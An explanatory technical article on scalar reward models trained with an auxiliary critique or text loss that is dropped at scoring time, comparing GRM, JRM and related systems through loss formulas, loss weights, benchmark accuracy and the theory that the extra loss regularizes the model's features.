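# Training scalar reward models to write critiques that are never used at scoring time

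## Scalar reward models and the critique that is thrown away

A reward model scores another model's outputs by how much people, or an AI system standing in for people, would prefer them. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several outputs or to train the other model. The most common type, the scalar reward model, gives each response a single number. Some researchers have also trained scalar reward models to write text, such as a critique of the response, and then turned the writing off after training. The resulting models need no more compute to run than ordinary scalar reward models, yet in several experiments they ranked responses more accurately. The reason is not obvious, but since the models write no text when scoring, any benefit must come from how learning to write changed them during training.

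### From preferences to a number

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, so developers collect comparisons. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Ranking four responses yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy, and they are also expensive. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes the usual substitute, which is to have a strong language model make the comparisons.

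*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a preference pair. The prompt asks how to get the last element of a list in Python. One response recommends index 0, which returns the first element, and the other recommends index −1, which is correct. The two responses are otherwise worded identically.

A scalar reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, which has a backbone and a language head. The backbone contains nearly all the layers. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a hidden state at each position, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers. The language head turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed the language head and trained the model to output one number instead. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the standard design, in which this number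 comes from a scalar head, a single linear layer that multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. The same kind of head works with vision-language backbones, which also take images.

A linear layer of that size can do very little by itself, so the hidden state must already contain nearly everything that separates a good answer from a bad one. This is why the backbone's training matters so much.

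### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training works by reducing a loss, a quantity that grows as the model's output gets worse. For scalar reward models the preference loss usually comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

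and the loss, when A is the response that the judge did prefer, is

$$L = -\ln P(A \succ B).$$

Suppose the model gives the index −1 answer a score of 1.2 and the index 0 answer a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.449, so the probability of the correct order is 1/1.449, or 69%. The loss is −ln 0.690, which is 0.371. Swapping the two scores lowers the probability to 31% and raises the loss to 1.171. Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.693.

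The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a single score means nothing on its own. The gap also determines how strongly training adjusts the scores. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model gives to the wrong order, here 0.31, and shrinks towards zero as the gap widens.

The loss carries no information about *why* one response is better. A preference label carries at most one bit of information, and any feature that sorts the training pairs correctly will lower the loss, whether that feature is correct code or mere length. Zhou and colleagues note that responses sampled independently often differ in length, formatting and style, which gives a model many shortcuts to learn. (Their near-identical Python answers come from a procedure meant to remove such shortcuts.) Reward models also overfit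 quickly, meaning that they fit their training data at the expense of new data. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

### Adding text to the training

A critique is text that describes what is good or bad about a response. For the wrong Python answer, it might be "Index 0 returns the first element; the last is at −1." Unlike the preference label, this critique identifies the mistake.

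A reward model that has kept its language head can learn to write critiques as any language model learns to write, by predicting each next token of the target text. The text loss is larger the less probability the language head gave to the correct token. Developers add this loss to the preference loss as an auxiliary loss, an extra objective included for its effect on the weights and not for the output it trains. If the model never generates the text when scoring, the added loss is a training-only text loss, or a training-only critique loss when the target text is a critique. The natural comparison is a ranking-only baseline, the same reward model trained with the preference loss alone.

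The target text can be something other than a critique. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses a response from the preference data as the target for its Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). Zhou and colleagues use a response written by a stronger model. The main example that uses critiques is JRM, a reward model for image editing from *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026).

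Joint training like this predates all of these systems. Lambert recounts that the 2021 paper behind GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, trained its verifiers to label solutions as correct or incorrect while keeping the original language-modelling loss. Later work mostly dropped that loss.

### Three places for the text

Reward models that use text do so in one of three ways, which differ in what the model writes at scoring time and what the score depends on.

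| Arrangement | Text written at scoring time | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training-only text loss | None | Scalar head, from a hidden state at the end of the prompt and response |
| Critique-then-score model | A critique | Scalar head, from a hidden state after the prompt, response and critique |
| Generative reward model | Usually a critique or other reasoning, then a choice or grade | Language head; software extracts the choice or grade from the text |

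When the text loss is used only in training, scoring takes one pass of the backbone over the prompt and response, as in the ranking-only baseline. Writing a critique first adds a step for each token in the critique. This extra computation is tolerable for a few hundred judgments, but much less so in a training run that scores every sampled output.

Critique-then-score models have that drawback. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its model, CLoud, with a response about improving reward models. CLoud writes that the suggestions are correct but leave out one method, and its scalar head then gives the response a score of 0.379. The critique can also come from a separate model. Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier system, SynRM, that appends a stronger model's critique to the response both in training and at scoring time.

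A generative reward model has no scalar head. The prompt template in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) has the model read two chatbot responses, briefly summarize the reasons for its choice, and then answer A or B. *EnGRICH* (2026) keeps this order and also grades the critique by matching its claims against a checklist drawn from human feedback. Grading the critique is useful because a model can pick the right letter for bad reasons.

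Besides requiring more computation, verdicts in text lack the numerical flexibility of a scalar, which also converts directly into a preference probability, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. They trained a scalar model and a generative one from the same 4-billion-parameter model, then measured how well each model's rankings correlated with the reference order, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On test data like the training data, the scalar model scored 0.673 and the generative one 0.588. They also argue that scalar models tend to rely on superficial cues and handle unfamiliar or reasoning-heavy prompts badly, so neither type is better in every respect.

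The names for these reward models vary. JRM's developers call scalar models "discriminative", and Ankner and colleagues call them "classic". Wu puts models that combine scalars with critiques in a separate "semi-scalar" class, while another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), treats models that write a critique and output a scalar as a special type of generative reward model. Neither label shows whether the critique exists before the score, which is the distinction that matters below.

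### Why the position of the score matters

These language models are causal, so the hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The usual scalar head uses the hidden state at the last token of the response, while JRM's uses the one at a special token appended to the input. Any critique the model wrote would come after that token.

So if the model computes the scalar before any critique token exists, the critique can affect the score only through the weights it changed in training. In symbols, write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $c$ for the critique, $\theta$ for the backbone's weights, $h$ for the hidden state and $w$ for the scalar head. The two kinds of score are then

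$$r = w \cdot h(x, y;\, \theta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r = w \cdot h(x, y, c;\, \theta).$$

The left-hand formula, for a training-only text loss, has no $c$ in it because critiques only influenced $\theta$ during training, through the text loss. The right-hand formula is for a critique-then-score model, where a different critique can change the score even with the same weights.

For the wrong Python answer, a critique-then-score model can write that index 0 is the first element, then score the answer with that sentence in its context. A model that uses a critique loss only in training has to score the answer without that sentence. The error can lower the score only if the backbone registers it in a single pass, and training on other critiques can at most make this more likely.

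Developers can therefore delete the language head after training without changing the scores. They can also keep it. Yang and colleagues note that JRM's language head remains available for diagnosis and has no effect on the reward. A critique generated this way comes from the same backbone as the score and may well agree with it, but the score was not computed from the critique, so it would be a mistake to treat the critique as the reason for the score.

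### How reward models are used and judged

In best-of-n selection, a language model generates n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual algorithm has been Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

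Both can go wrong because a reward model only approximates what people want, and selecting hard for its score also selects for its mistakes. Overoptimization is the point at which raising the score no longer raises true quality, or begins to lower it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized against the smaller models, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and a better reward model moves the peak to a larger $d$ or a higher gold score.

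More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under that law, a developer must square the number of comparisons to double the divergence the data can support. These slow returns are a reason to seek more training signal from each pair, and a critique is one possible source.

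The quickest way to test a reward model is to measure its accuracy on a preference benchmark, a fixed set of prompts for which the better response is already known. *RewardBench* (2024) covers chat, reasoning and safety with trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Accuracy is the share of trios in which the chosen response gets the higher score, so guessing earns 50%. The size of the gap does not matter, so scores of 1.2 and 0.4 count the same as 0.41 and 0.40. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder because it sets one correct response against three wrong ones in most categories, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model led the paper's results with 84.1%, ahead of much larger general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%.

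A reward model's accuracy only imperfectly predicts its usefulness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that their newer benchmark tracked best-of-n performance well, but that reinforcement learning results could drop sharply when the reward model and the model being trained came from different model families. An accuracy gain from a training-only text loss therefore still needs to be tested in best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

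### Three explanations of the gain

There are three main accounts of what the text contributes, and more than one of them could be true.

- Training on preferences alone damages general-purpose representations that the backbone acquired in pretraining, and the text loss protects them.
- Critiques identify the features that make a response good or bad, and training on them teaches the backbone to represent those features when it scores.
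- A critique gives its full benefit only when the scalar head can draw on it at scoring time, so a training-only critique loss captures at most part of what critiques can offer.

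## How the two losses are trained together

A reward model with a training-only text loss learns from both losses in the same training step, because they are added together before the model's parameters are updated. GRM and JRM both work this way. They differ in the text they learn to predict and in how much the text loss counts, though the second difference is harder to compare than their published settings suggest.

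### One training step

Take the two Python answers again, and suppose that a developer has a critique of each. The software lays out one sequence of tokens per answer, in this order:

prompt → response → score token → critique

A scalar head like JRM's reads from a special token called the score token. Yang and colleagues append this token to an input consisting of an original image, an edited image and the editing instruction.

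1. The backbone computes a hidden state at every token of both sequences. The critiques already exist, so the model does not have to write them out one token at a time.
2. The scalar head turns the hidden state at each score token into a score. With scores of 1.2 for the correct answer and 0.4 for the wrong one, the preference loss is 0.371, as before.
3. The language head predicts each critique token from the hidden state just before it. The loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the language head gave it, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 37% costs 1 nat. Prompt and response tokens do not count.
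4. The software weights and adds the two losses, computes the gradient (how the total would change with each of the model's weights), and adjusts the weights to lower the total.

The critique is already in the sequence at step 2, but it comes after the score token, so it can't affect the score. A developer can therefore leave out the critiques at scoring time, and the scalar head will still get the kind of input it was trained on.

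GRM needs no extra tokens because its target text is the preferred response, which is already in the sequence. The language head predicts the response token by token, and the scalar head reads the hidden state at the end.

*Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar components in a different order. In its model, Critic-RM, the score token comes after the critique, making it a critique-then-score model.

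### Which loss changes which weights

| Part of the model | Preference loss changes it | Text loss changes it | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | Yes | No | Stays |
| Language head | No | Yes | Unused, so it can go |
| Backbone | Yes | Yes | Stays |
| Score token's embedding | Yes | Yes, if the critique follows it | Stays |

The text loss can therefore affect the score only by changing the backbone (or the score token's embedding, a single vector). This route is less direct than JRM's equations imply. They give both heads the same vector $h$, the final hidden state at the score token, but in a causal model the language head predicts only the first critique token from $h$. It predicts each later critique token from the hidden state at the token before, and those hidden states gather information from the response through the backbone's attention layers.

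The text loss trains the backbone to represent, somewhere in the sequence, that index 0 returns the first element, because a later critique token depends on it. It does not require that information to reach the final hidden state at the score token, which is the scalar head's input. The preference loss has to train the backbone to carry it there, so the scalar head may never use information that the text loss has made available.

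The language head can't always be removed after training, because some language models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens. GRM's model card on Hugging Face links to a plain Bradley-Terry model that the developers distilled using GRM's features.

### The joint objective and its settings

GRM and JRM combine the losses with the same formula:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{preference}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

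The text weight α lies between 0 and 1, and α = 0 gives the ranking-only baseline. With α = 0.7, a preference loss of 0.371 and a text loss of 1 nat give a total of 0.3 × 0.371 + 0.7 × 1, or about 0.811, most of which comes from the text loss.

JRM's preference loss is a variant of Bradley-Terry. The model's head gives each edited image two scores, one for following the instruction and one for visual quality. The loss treats each score as a normal distribution and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over it. A wide distribution moves the predicted probability towards 50%, which reduces the penalty on pairs that annotators labelled inconsistently.

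The formula leaves several choices open:

| Choice | GRM | JRM |
|---|---|---|
| Target text | The preferred response | GPT-5's critique of the edit |
| Text weight α | 0.01, or 0.001 with a linear scalar head | 0.7 |
| Combining the tokens | Sum, then a log-sigmoid with β = 0.1 | Sum, according to the published equation |
| Weights in training | Low-rank adapters, or all weights in one larger run | Apparently all weights |
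| Passes over the data | Two with adapters, one with all weights | Ten |

Whether the loss should cover both the preferred and the rejected response depends largely on the text the model learns to predict. Predicting a rejected response would teach the backbone to write bad answers, so GRM's standard loss covers only the preferred one. Yang and colleagues also tried two losses based on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. One of these losses also needs a reference model in memory. They chose the preferred-only loss because it took the least compute and was the most stable. A critique of a bad response, however, can itself be good text. Critic-RM's critique loss covers both responses, and a loss that covered only the preferred ones would give the model few descriptions of mistakes to learn from.

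GRM and JRM keep α fixed, while Critic-RM starts with the critique loss alone and phases in the preference loss during the last pass over the data. Yu and colleagues explain that the two losses need different amounts of training. One response can have many valid critiques, and the model benefits from seeing several. The preference label is the same on every pass, and reward models often overfit when trained for more than one pass. GRM's validation loss likewise levelled off during the second pass and did not improve in a third. JRM's ten passes at a fixed weight are unusual by this standard.

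The last choice is which weights to train. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. GRM's corrections have rank 32, so each can change its matrix in at most 32 independent directions. Since LoRA already limits how far the backbone can drift, a protective text loss probably helps less there than in full fine-tuning. JRM's listed settings include LoRA only for the image editor later trained against it, which suggests that all of the reward model's own weights were trained.

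### Comparing text weights across papers

The weight on the text loss, α, is 0.01 in GRM and 0.7 in JRM, and the preference loss gets the remaining 0.99 or 0.3. The ratio of text weight to preference weight is therefore 0.0101 for GRM and 2.33 for JRM, which is 231 times as large. These weights alone don't show how much the text loss contributes to each objective, because the two models compute that loss differently.

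For a prompt $x$ and preferred response $y$, GRM's text loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language head gives to the whole response. An ordinary language-modelling loss would be $-\ln \pi(y \mid x)$, without β or the sigmoid.

The logarithm of the whole response's probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. For a response of 200 tokens at −1 nat each, the sum is −200, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives −20. The gradient of the loss with respect to that sum is

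$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(-20)\big) \approx -0.1$$

because σ(−20) is only about two billionths. Each token's log-probability contributes equally to the sum, so the loss pulls each of them upwards with a strength of 0.1. Multiplying by α = 0.01 leaves a pull of 0.001 per token.

At this length the sigmoid has almost no effect, and β acts as a second text weight inside the loss. The sigmoid matters only for texts that are very short or to which the model already assigns high probability. For example, with five tokens at −1 nat each, the pull before weighting would be 0.062 instead of 0.1.

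If this is right, an ordinary log-likelihood loss with α = 0.001 should produce nearly the same model, since its pull per token is also 0.001. Yang and colleagues tested that version on a 2-billion-parameter model. With 400,000 training pairs, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of standard GRM's on all three test sets. With 40,000 pairs, the differences reached 2 points, but neither version was consistently more accurate. Raising α to 0.005 in the log-likelihood version, which makes the pull five times as strong, lowered accuracy on one test set from 80.7% to 72.4%.

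JRM uses an ordinary language-modelling loss, so the weight on each critique token depends on whether the code sums or averages the token losses. For a 200-token critique with α = 0.7, each token has a weight of 0.7 if the losses are summed and 0.7/200, or 0.0035, if they are averaged. The published equation is a sum. However, Yang and colleagues trained JRM with the Transformers library, whose standard language-modelling loss averages over tokens, and researchers often write a sum in the paper when their code takes an average. JRM therefore probably averages, but it is worth checking the code before reusing the 0.7.

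The preference weights also differ, so the table shows each pull divided by the preference weight. This makes the comparison fairer because both teams used Adam-type optimizers, which largely cancel the gradient's overall size but preserve the balance between the losses.

| Version, for a 200-token text | α | Pull per token | Preference weight | Pull ÷ preference weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, standard | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.0010 |
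| GRM, log-likelihood | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |
| GRM, larger weight | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| JRM, if it averages | 0.7 | 0.0035 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| JRM, if it sums | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

JRM's text loss is either about 12 times or about 2,300 times as strong as GRM's, depending on one line of code. The published weights imply a ratio of 231, which is wrong in either case.

GRM did worse on out-of-distribution data with α = 0.1 than with 0.01. If JRM averages, its text loss has almost the same relative weight as GRM's at α = 0.1, yet JRM's developers chose this setting after trying several. In that case, a weight that is too high for one reward model can suit another. The difference in target text may be the reason, but the models also differ in backbone, training data and task.

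These corrected figures are still rough. When the loss is averaged over tokens, each token in a 400-token critique gets half the pull of one in a 200-token critique, whereas GRM's pull barely depends on length. Pull on a log-probability is also an imperfect measure of change in the backbone, because tokens that the model already predicts confidently produce little gradient further down. The best weight can also change within a single project. GRM's standard scalar head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, and when its developers replaced it with a linear head, they found that α = 0.001 worked better than 0.01. The size of each loss's gradient on the backbone would be a more informative number to publish.

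### When the losses conflict

Both losses change the backbone, and they may call for opposite changes. Write $g_p$ for the gradient of the preference loss on the backbone's weights and $g_t$ for that of the text loss. After a small step of plain gradient descent with step size η, the preference loss changes by about

$$-\eta\left[(1-\alpha)\,|g_p|^2 + \alpha\, g_p \cdot g_t\right]$$

The dot product $g_p \cdot g_t$ is positive when the gradients point in similar directions and negative when they conflict. Suppose $g_p$ has length 1, $g_t$ has length 3, and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2, a mild conflict. The dot product is then −0.6. With α = 0.01, the bracket is 0.984 and the preference loss falls almost as fast as it would alone. With α = 0.7, the bracket is −0.12, so the step increases the preference loss. The bracket is zero at α = 0.625 in this example.

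The total loss can hide this, because it keeps falling as long as the text loss improves enough. Plotting the two losses separately and comparing the preference loss with that of a ranking-only baseline on the same data can reveal it. A more direct check is to compute the cosine between the two losses' gradients on the same batch every few hundred steps. Unrelated gradients in a model with billions of weights have a cosine close to zero, so even a small negative value suggests that the losses conflict if it persists over many batches.

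Yang and colleagues report that JRM's preference loss fell faster and more steadily with the text loss than without it, and they conclude that the objectives are complementary. This result suggests that the text gradient wasn't cancelling much of the preference gradient. They also plot the size of the overall gradient, which was initially larger at higher text weights but settled within the first pass. That plot can't show whether the two gradients conflict, because conflict depends on the angle between them.

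Some conflict may be useful. If longer responses usually win in the training pairs, training can reduce the preference loss quickly by making the backbone represent length in place of other features. A text loss would counteract that change, because predicting the text requires more information than its length. The preference loss on the training pairs would then fall more slowly while accuracy on new pairs improved. The deciding test is therefore accuracy on held-out pairs, preferably out-of-distribution ones, and a negative cosine is only a reason to run that test at a lower α.

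### What it costs

GRM's text loss adds no tokens for the backbone to process. The extra work is running the language head on the response tokens, which is not always trivial. In Gemma 2B, one of the models used for GRM, the matrix that predicts the next token holds about a fifth of all the weights. Training a reward model on 40,000 pairs took about 30 GPU hours on A6000 GPUs for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 94 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The GRM paper compares its method with an ensemble of three reward models, a common way to make scores more robust, which requires training and running all three.

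Training with a critique loss takes more computation because the critique's tokens also go through the backbone. If the images, instruction and response take up 1,000 tokens and the critique 200, training needs roughly 20% more computation. It also requires a source of critiques. For JRM, GPT-5 wrote them for 200,000 training samples, whereas Critic-RM avoids using a stronger teacher by having the starting model write several critiques per response and filtering out unreliable ones.

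The JRM paper reports that training took 40 to 50 GPU hours on eight H800 cards. Ten passes over 200,000 samples in 45 GPU hours would mean about 12 samples per second on each card, which is very fast for an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, so the figure may refer to hours on the whole eight-card machine. Neither paper reports what share of training time the text loss takes.

Scoring takes practically no extra compute. JRM's score token adds one token to the input, and GRM's hidden layer adds about 2 million weights to a model with more than 2 billion.

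## The view that the text loss protects what the model already knows

If the text loss protects the backbone's pretrained representations by limiting how much preference training changes them, it improves the reward model as a regularizer, and the model need not learn anything about quality from the text itself. GRM's developers gave this protection as their main reason for adding a text loss.

### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

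The idea comes from image classification. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained model to a new task. Linear probing trains only a new linear head on top of a frozen backbone, while fine-tuning trains both. Fine-tuning was more accurate on average on images like the training images (85.1% against 82.9%), but less accurate on ten out-of-distribution test sets (59.3% against 66.2%). In one of these tests, a model trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings.

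A model with two inputs and one feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the pretrained feature is $0.707x_1 + 0.707x_2$, so the head only has to learn the right multiplier. Suppose also that every training example has $x_2 = 0$.

- Linear probing learns a multiplier of 1.414. The output is $x_1 + x_2$, which is correct for every input.
- Fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and adjusts the feature at the same time. Since $x_2$ is always 0, the gradient never changes the feature's weight on it. The weight on $x_1$ grows to 1.132 and the multiplier stops at 0.884, because their product is 1. The output is $x_1 + 0.62x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly and is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not 0.

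In the figures above, the damage happens even with infinitely small steps and a head that starts at zero, so it doesn't depend on large, uninformative gradients from a randomly initialized head. The head starts with the wrong weights, and the features change while those weights are corrected. Kumar and colleagues proved that in a linear model with good enough pretrained features, this keeps out-of-distribution error above a certain level throughout training, so early stopping doesn't solve the problem. Even when they used the out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

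Their remedy, which used no text loss, was to train the head with the backbone frozen and then fine-tune the whole model. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose to 68.9%, and on one dataset the features moved about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning.

A text loss could make the features harder to change, though it can't give the scalar head a better start. In the example, if a second head already used the feature correctly, its loss would counteract the change in the weight on $x_1$. GRM's text loss holds the features in place imperfectly because its minimum is not at the pretrained weights. It falls with any change that makes the preferred responses more predictable. Yang and colleagues list adaptation to the preference data as a second benefit, so a gain in accuracy could come from that adaptation or from protecting the features.

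If protection is the whole explanation, the text loss should help most when preference pairs are scarce and when the test data differ from the training data. The subject of the text should matter little, and training the scalar head first should produce part of the gain.

### GRM's accuracy results

Yang and colleagues trained reward models on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets, and held out 8,000 pairs as an in-distribution test. They used two out-of-distribution tests: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chatbot responses. The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma 2B, which was apparently also the backbone in the 8,000-pair runs.

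| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen backbone | Ranking-only baseline | GRM | GRM's gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 2.9 |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 | 6.8 |
| 8,000 | MT-Bench | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 | 2.1 |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 | 2.7 |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 | 8.4 |
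| 40,000 | MT-Bench | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 | 3.9 |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 1.1 |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 6.4 |
| 400,000 | MT-Bench | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 2.2 |

The 8,000-pair rows contain the most direct sign of distortion in a reward model. On HHH-Alignment, freezing the backbone beat fine-tuning it by 3.7 points, although fine-tuning was better in-distribution. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory. On its own, I think it is weak confirmation, because HHH-Alignment has only 221 comparisons, so 3.7 points is about eight of them, and the two models tied on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs or more, fine-tuning won on all three tests.

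The gains fit the prediction about distribution shift fairly well. They are larger out of distribution than in distribution, except on MT-Bench at 8,000 pairs. They fit the prediction about scarce data less well. Averaged over the two out-of-distribution tests, the gain rises from 4.3 points at 400,000 pairs to 6.2 at 40,000, but falls to 4.5 at 8,000, where it should be largest. The paper gives one number per model and no spread across training runs, so some of this may be noise.

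GRM's advantage with little data is clearer on RewardBench. With a linear scalar head, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from the baseline's 68.2% to 78.3% when trained on 40,000 pairs, and from 76.3% to 79.5% on 400,000. GRM with a tenth of the data therefore beat the baseline with all of it. About three fifths of the ten-point gain comes from the reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. But scores in that category are volatile, as two other modifications of the preference loss scored 43.6% and 79.7% on the same backbone and data.

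Those two were a margin loss, which demands a wider score gap when the annotated ratings are further apart, and label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. Yang and colleagues also averaged the scores of their three-model ensemble. On HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, the results for Gemma 2B were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 68.8 |
| Margin loss | 69.8 |
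| Ranking-only baseline | 70.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.2 |
| GRM | 78.7 |

With 400,000 pairs the ensemble came closer, at 76.8% against GRM's 79.8%, and on MT-Bench it was slightly ahead. None of these alternatives acts directly on the hidden states, so their weaker results suggest that regularization in general is not enough. (The published formula for label smoothing has the same score gap in both of its terms, which reduces it to the ordinary loss multiplied by 0.8. This is probably a misprint. If the code matches it, the differences of three to four points between label smoothing and the baseline on RewardBench at 40,000 pairs are mostly noise.)

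The type of text loss also mattered when data were scarce. With 40,000 pairs, the DPO loss with a reference model raised HHH-Alignment accuracy by only 1.3 points, while the loss on preferred responses raised it by 8.4. DPO can widen the gap between the two responses' probabilities while making both less likely, so it does less to preserve the model's ability to generate text. If the text loss helps by protecting that ability, DPO should give a smaller gain, as it did here. With 400,000 pairs, the two losses performed almost equally well.

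The HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench comparisons don't isolate the effect of the text loss, because the ranking-only baseline has a linear scalar head, whereas standard GRM's head has a hidden layer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, raised a vision-language reward model's accuracy on one benchmark from 71.2% to 76.5% just by replacing a linear head with a two-layer one. The head can't explain the Mistral results above, since both models there had linear heads. Yang and colleagues also varied GRM's text weight and found that α = 0 gave worse out-of-distribution accuracy than values such as 0.01, which is better evidence that the text loss itself contributes.

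A protective loss could also explain why GRM did worse at α = 0.1. Holding the backbone too firmly would stop it from adapting to the task, and the frozen backbone did poorly when data was plentiful. JRM shows no such early drop. Yang and colleagues, who developed it, found that every text weight from 0.3 to 0.9 beat α = 0. On one of two image-editing benchmarks, accuracy was still rising at 0.9, where it reached 70.9%, compared with 65.2% without the critique loss. The weights are not comparable across the two models, but it would be surprising if a loss that only restrained the backbone kept helping at such high weights.

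GRM's largest gains came from runs that used low-rank adapters, where a protective loss should help less because the backbone can change less. In the one larger run that trained all the weights, GRM with Llama 3 8B scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX, another team's reward model with the same backbone and training data. This gain is smaller even though the backbone could change more. However, the dataset was also larger, which should shrink the gain, so the comparison is inconclusive. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much the hidden states changed in any of these runs.

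### Deriving the text loss

GRM's developers have a second argument, which concerns what happens when another model optimizes against the reward. They start by adding an adversarial policy to the training objective. A policy here is a language model considered as a way of choosing responses, and this one chooses them to exploit the reward model:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ L_{\text{preference}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi J(\theta,\pi) \Big\}$$

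$$J(\theta,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$J$ combines the policy's average score with a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Between two reward models that fit the preference pairs equally well, the objective favours the one that gives the policy less to exploit.

1. **Solve for the policy.** The best policy has a closed form. It multiplies each response's reference probability by an exponential of its score, then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

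$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad \max_\pi J = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\ln Z(x)]$$

2. **Fix the zero point.** Subtracting 100 from every score leaves the preference loss unchanged but lowers $\beta \ln Z$ by 100, so training could reduce the objective forever without learning anything. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, deal with this by choosing a calibration policy $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, whose responses must have an average score of zero.

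3. **Turn the adversarial term into a text loss.** Rearranging the closed form gives $r_\theta = \beta\ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\ln Z$. The left side averages zero over the calibration policy's responses, so

$$\max_\pi J = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\ln \pi^*(y\mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The reference term is constant, which leaves the ordinary language-modelling loss of $\pi^*$ on the calibration policy's responses. If these are the preferred responses in the dataset, this is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses.

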